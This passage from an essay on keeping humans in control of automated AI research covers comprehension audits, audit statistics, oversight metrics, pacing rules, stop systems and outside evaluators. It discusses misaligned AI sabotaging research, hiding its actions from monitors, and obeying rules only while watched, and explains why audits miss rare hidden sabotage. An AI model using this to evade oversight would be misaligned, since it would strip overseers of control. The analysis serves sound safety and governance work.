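The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps that are in less important areas or that appeared when someone left the team, and it comes with a deadline for closing them.

When a team fails a test, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the team's work, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands that work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

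The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If it still disagrees, it can appeal to an audit review board, which might be a regulator. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second examination. The pause stays in force during the appeal.

Two fictional cases, which Claude Fable wrote and Bodkin and colleagues edited, show what Bodkin and colleagues would count as passing or failing. In the first, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the lead replies that the program ignores that run. In fact the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the other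 runs, so it could choose a version that never finished testing. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. The research lead in the earlier example, who signed off the faulty grading program, might well have failed on a similar question.

In the second case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test, gets a normal result and reports that one. The engineer can't explain the first result or justify discarding it. The team still passes, because the engineer understands the test and admits the mistake in reasoning. The auditors only recommend better practice. This encourages staff to be honest, but it also lets a team pass an audit with a badly tested model.

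### How many audits it takes

Suppose staff don't understand a fraction *f* of the company's work. A piece chosen at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of being one they do understand, so the probability that they understand all of *n* pieces is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a probability *P* of finding at least one piece they don't understand, the auditors need this many audits, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

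If staff don't understand a quarter of the work and the auditors want a 99% chance of discovering this, the formula gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), which is just over 16. The auditors therefore need to do 17 audits, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest number for three months.

Suppose staff understand everything except the one item in 10,000 that a misaligned system has sabotaged. The auditors need about 23,000 audits (ln(0.1) / ln(0.9999)) for a 90% chance of picking a sabotaged item.

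| Share of work that staff don't understand | Audits for a 50% chance of finding some | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Bodkin and colleagues' estimates for a pilot imply that each audit would take about 45 hours of auditors' time. At that rate, 17 audits would take under 800 hours and 23,000 would take about a million. Auditors could improve their chances of finding sabotage by following warning signs, but a system hiding sabotage would avoid creating any. The team might also understand a sabotaged program well enough to pass the audit if the harm lay in one obscure line.

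Comprehension audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but not rare, deliberate sabotage. They might still help against sabotage indirectly, because staff who understand most of their work are more likely to notice anything odd in it.

Even for widespread loss, 17 audits is optimistic because it assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only 70% of the time, they would need 24 audits. Even if auditors were perfect, after 17 passes in a row they could be 95% confident only that staff understood at least about 84% of the work.

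### Objections and replies

An employee who can't explain what 500 agents did could take the blame for a workload that executives set, becoming a moral crumple zone. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid the company to punish anyone for a poor answer, and the auditors would grade the team's work rather than individuals. Coworkers would still remember whose answer had delayed a release. But a failed audit could protect that employee, because it would record before any accident that nobody on the team understood the work.

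Staff might also rehearse their answers. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditor in the first fictional case found the gap by asking follow-up questions. But an agent can write a study guide in minutes, so even two days' notice may be too long. A worse problem is that the employee and the auditor might both have learned about the work from the same model. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors prepare with AI, provided they can then run the meeting from their own knowledge. If the model had left something out, the employee could give a fluent but incomplete answer and the auditor could accept it. To catch this, auditors would have to read some of the original records.

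The auditors may depend on the company they examine. Few organisations have the expertise to do these audits, there are few leading AI companies to audit, and those companies mostly choose whether to let auditors in. An auditor who fails a team just before a launch may not be invited back. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy would be compulsory outside audits by an auditor the company doesn't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

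The meetings would take up little staff time, about seven hours per audit on the pilot's figures. Learning the work well enough to pass would take much longer. The engineer in the earlier example, who reads 1% of what 500 agents produce, would have to read much more or run fewer agents. Bodkin and colleagues want audits to slow automation in this way. But a company that was alone in accepting the delay could fall behind its rivals, which is one reason they hope regulators will eventually require audits.

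The hardest objection to answer is that AI research may outgrow any human's understanding. Bodkin and colleagues reply that staff don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can. This makes the audits feasible in 2026, but it leaves out the question that matters most for misalignment, which is what goals the model has learned. A team could explain its code and experiments perfectly without knowing the answer.

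The exemption also wouldn't help if agents invented training methods that no person could understand. The team would then fail every audit, and the company would have to give up either the methods or the audits. Bodkin and colleagues would keep requiring human oversight until someone produced a strong safety case for doing without it. That rule is reasonable, but it would make a company give up the methods just when they were most valuable.

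### The proposed pilot

No company had tried a comprehension audit when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026. They suggest a pilot in which two outside auditors spend about two weeks learning a leading developer's systems and then carry out at least 22 audits over three months. If there were a tenth of the work that staff didn't understand, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one example. The pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the auditors' training.

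The two auditors would grade each team separately, and the pilot would succeed on this point if they agreed on at least 90% of their ratings. They would also record minor gaps in understanding and check whether signs such as a fall in review comments had predicted them.

Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors found hardly any gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy. The auditors could partly settle this by also testing volunteers on work they had no part in. If those volunteers passed too, passing would not show that the staff understood their work.

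The pilot would not be binding, so a failed examination wouldn't pause anything. The pilot would show whether the examination works, but not whether executives would hold back a profitable model because an employee couldn't answer a question.

### Measuring the loss of oversight

A company could instead collect statistics on how much people still oversee the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people work as hard as ever, because agents may produce more work or riskier work.

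One measure is to survey the people involved in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power or when to release a model. They would say whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI had been and describe how they had overseen it. The company could add these questions to the form people already complete when they sign off a training run. The answers would help show when an AI had in effect made a decision that was formally a human's, although Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might play down the AI's part to protect their reputations.

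Another measure is the share of defects in AI-produced work that get past human review. The company would take random samples of code, analyses and training logs, and record who had reviewed each item, what was wrong with it and when someone found out. If reviewers had caught 30 of the 40 defects eventually found in the first quarter's sample, but only 16 of 40 a year later, the share they missed would have risen from 25% to 60%. This measure leaves out defects that nobody ever finds. Defects are also easier to find in code than in research, where experts may disagree about what counts as one.

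Four other measures also bear on oversight:

| Measure | What the company records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of oversight | How often its checks catch an AI that it has told to sabotage research | Staged sabotage may differ from the real thing |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The most skilful attempts may never appear |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output, compared with other work | Hours don't show how carefully people read |
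| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | Actual practice may be looser than the policy |

Red-teaming is the best of these methods for dealing with rare sabotage, which comprehension audits can't address. Auditors would need thousands of audits to come across one act of sabotage, but a company can stage 100 and count how many its checks catch. METR's staff have already done similar exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic.

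### Why a number needs a threshold

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how high its published automation figures would have to rise before it slowed down. Anthropic would have no stated duty to act if the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from 26% to 60%. Executives could always argue that the newest models were more reliable, or that a rival was close behind. A company can resist such arguments more easily if it agrees on a threshold before a particular launch depends on it.

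A good threshold for automation is hard to choose. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could define useful limits for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. People can also meet a numerical target without improving anything. If a company required staff to review 80% of changes, they could do it by clicking "approve" faster. An oral examination is harder to game, which is a good reason to base the threshold on understanding.

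Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their measures show automation that has already happened, so the best time to act may have passed by the time the figures look alarming. They add that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate the figures to avoid regulation. Even without thresholds, auditors could use the figures to decide where to look, and Bodkin and colleagues would use similar ones for that purpose.

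### How reactor operators prove what they know

The nuclear industry already uses tests with consequences. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor operator's licence covers one plant and expires after six years. Operators take a written examination at least every two years. They also take a practical test every year, in which they must show both "an understanding of" the actions they may need to take and the ability to perform them.

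The rules also address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can take charge again. Operators also practise certain emergencies every year, usually on a simulator, including a loss of coolant, the kind of accident that the operators at Three Mile Island misread. An AI company could hold the planted-bug tests that Lin and colleagues propose on a similar schedule.

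The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also sets thresholds for each plant as a whole. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, a plant has a performance deficiency if more than 20% of its operators or crews fail. A failure rate of 50% or more can lead to an inspection of the plant's training. Plants write and run the examinations themselves, but the NRC can run its own if it loses confidence in them. If there were too few outside auditors, AI companies could similarly do most audits themselves and let outsiders check a sample.

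A threshold of 20% could work even with the pilot's 22 audits, where it would mean five or more failures. If staff understood 90% of the work, the company would cross the threshold by chance only about 6% of the time. If they understood 60%, the company would cross it about 97% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues would pause the affected releases after a single failure. A company could keep that rule and use the 20% threshold to decide when to slow its research as a whole.

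The comparison with reactors is imperfect because the physics of a reactor is well understood and its design changes slowly. American bank regulators, who have long expected banks to check the models they use, left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance in 2026 because it was too new and changing too quickly. Examiners at a nuclear plant can use much the same list of possible failures every year, whereas auditors at an AI company would need new questions for almost every piece of work.

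## Rules that keep decisions with people

A company can learn from a comprehension audit that its staff no longer understand their agents' work, but people need other rules before they can act on the result. These rules can give them the right to decide, time to think, or a way to stop the agents, or can let outsiders see what is happening. Many are companies' own policies, which OpenAI and Anthropic wrote or tightened after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. All of them can fail if staff approve whatever the AI recommends.

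### The right to decide

The simplest rule reserves a decision for a human. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's March 2024 statement, which scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on in Beijing, requires explicit human approval and assistance for any AI system to copy or improve itself. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.

A heavily automated developer might start thousands of new copies a day, so it would have to decide how many copies one approval can cover. Without a limit, an executive could approve a year's copying with one signature. "Assistance" is a stricter condition because people have to take part in the work, but the statement doesn't specify how much.

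At OpenAI, people decide on larger steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review between stages. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. By August 2026 OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

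The reviewers also need documents to review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, since each new level of ability brings new complexity.

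Reviews like these are most useful for a few large decisions, but agents can make thousands of smaller changes between reviews. The reviewers may also have authority in name only if agents wrote the tests and the safety case, as they mostly did for Safer-4 in *AI 2027*. A company could reduce this problem by requiring at least one important test that its human staff design and run themselves.

Microsoft wants to build the rule into its models' behaviour. Its draft code of conduct for models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a model that followed the code perfectly could leave its users with nothing to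 do but approve its proposals. A misaligned model might follow the code only while it expected someone to check.

### Time to decide

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, wants to limit how fast AI advances. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or in the world. The group's August 2026 proposals include a cap on the computing power a company may use for research, and a delay before a new model may do AI research. The cap would limit how many agents and experiments a company can run at once, and the delay would interrupt the cycle in which each model helps to build the next.

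Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He doesn't want to halt training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn much from current models, and he argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

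*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

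If a company produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by up to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because older models could continue the research during the wait, but this would also add to the staff's unread work while they were supposed to be catching up. If they spent the wait reading AI-written reports about the new model, they would probably approve it just as they would have without the wait.

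On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits based on ability instead of time. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He published the company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, agents could become much better at research and much harder to supervise without reaching an agreed limit.

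A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, but that an agreement may be hard to reach. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has acknowledged that a pause would require participation by the leading companies and a credible way to show that they had slowed.

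Some critics don't trust the companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's earlier call for coordination was a genuine call to slow down. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier gives the critics some support, although it came out before the company announced its 14-day wait. Amodei's proposals could be good whatever his motives, but his motives matter to whether a promise is enough, since Anthropic could shorten its wait whenever a rival got ahead.

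### The power to stop

OpenAI has built a central system for stopping model output in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including agent training and testing. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and is also meant to halt it if Control Room itself breaks down.

Some AI jobs now stop without a human decision. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. OpenAI also has AI systems that read models' reasoning, investigate anything suspicious and alert staff. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts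 a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

Under the 30-minute rule, agents have to stop unless a person lets them continue, whereas under management by exception they usually carry on unless a person objects. In the earlier OpenAI case, a run went on for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing an alert. This rule might have stopped it about two hours sooner.

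It would not have helped on June 27, 2026, when OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. The company took 55 days to begin containing the problem, and almost none of that time fell between a decision to stop and the stop itself, so a faster switch wouldn't have helped either. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) also mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as a reason for OpenAI to revise its procedures.

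OpenAI has been willing to stop costly work once it sees a clear problem. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, cites two concerns at the time, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

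OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a smaller pause. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff a model for long tasks, then withdrew access when the model failed during use in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. The company used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

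In each case, the company stopped after someone or something had detected bad behaviour. Staff might never use the switch against a system that hid its actions, especially if they let an AI investigator decide which alerts mattered. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it could not stop a copy of the system running on somebody else's computers.

### Witnesses from outside

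Outsiders can notice problems that staff have missed or have reasons to ignore. Amodei wants every leading developer to take in embedded evaluators from an independent organisation, such as METR, and give them the same sort of access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

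Embedded evaluators could see a suspicious training run while it was happening, whereas METR's team reached OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. But the evaluators would have the same difficulty as the staff if they learned about the work mainly from AI-written summaries. They would also be less independent than bank supervisors if the company could choose them, send them home or remove evidence from their reports. OpenAI has backed two California bills that might help, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

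Employees can also be witnesses if the law protects them. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If agents took over that job, fewer people would be protected, and the law doesn't protect agents that report the developer.

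Laws on AI mostly developed around products that companies sell, and they deal less clearly with models used only inside the company that made them:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it requires for models used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state summaries of their assessments |
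| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, which lawmakers used as a model when they amended it |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | Unclear |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers write their own assessments and send summaries every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They don't need the state's permission to start using a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's rules. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight, though that is the risk that matters most at a heavily automated developer.

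In May 2026 it was still unclear whether the EU law applies to internal models, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). The law covers companies that put an AI system into service, which can include using it themselves, and it may also apply if people in the EU use the system's output. But it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market. A developer could argue that these exemptions cover agents whose only job is to build the next model. However, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which would make little sense if such research were always exempt.

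EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee who reports a dangerous internal model may have trouble relying on these protections if it is unclear whether the Act applies to that model.

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that inspectors never see. Amodei argues that following an AI safety law should not shield a company from liability for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Keeping this liability would be especially useful where a law requires human approval, because a company could otherwise defend itself with a signature from someone who did not understand what they were approving.

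### Three hundred people and 300,000 agents

Suppose the 300,000 agents at the company in the earlier example finish a more capable successor and recommend that it take over their research.

A rule that protects people's right to decide would require named people to approve a change. If they had only the agents' safety case to rely on, they would probably approve it, and the rule would mainly determine whom to blame later. They would have better grounds to refuse if the company had also kept 20 of its staff working on tests that the agents did not design or grade.

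A 90-day wait would let the staff check much larger random samples than a 14-day wait, though they still could not read everything. In 90 days, all 300 of them, reading full-time, could get through about ten seconds of the fast agents' output. At ten minutes per change, 100 people could read about 48,000 changes in 14 days, enough for a 95% chance of including a fault that affects one change in 16,000. In 90 days they could read about 300,000, enough for the same chance of including a fault that affects one in 100,000. They would still have to recognise the fault, and choose the samples without the agents' help.

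A cap on computing would change the company far more. To give the staff ten minutes for every agent-workday, the company would have to cut its agents from 300,000 to 4,800. Few companies would accept that unless the law required their rivals to do the same.

The power to stop would let any authorised employee halt all the agents in 35 seconds, but the staff would first have to deal with the alarms. If one agent in 1,000 set off a false alarm each day, and each alarm took half an hour to check, the checks would occupy 19 people. At one agent in 100, they would occupy 188 people, well over half the staff. The company would then be tempted to let AI clear the alarms. The rule that unanswered alarms stop the work would remain, but it would rarely take effect because AI would answer almost every alarm.

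Four embedded evaluators would barely increase the amount people could read, but they could make secrets much harder to keep. In the earlier example, the five employees who understood a dangerous plan together had just under a 10% chance of exposing it. Adding four evaluators who each had a 30% chance would raise that to 78%. Quarterly summaries under a law like SB 53 would be a much weaker check by themselves, because the agents would do about 82 million workdays of work between summaries.
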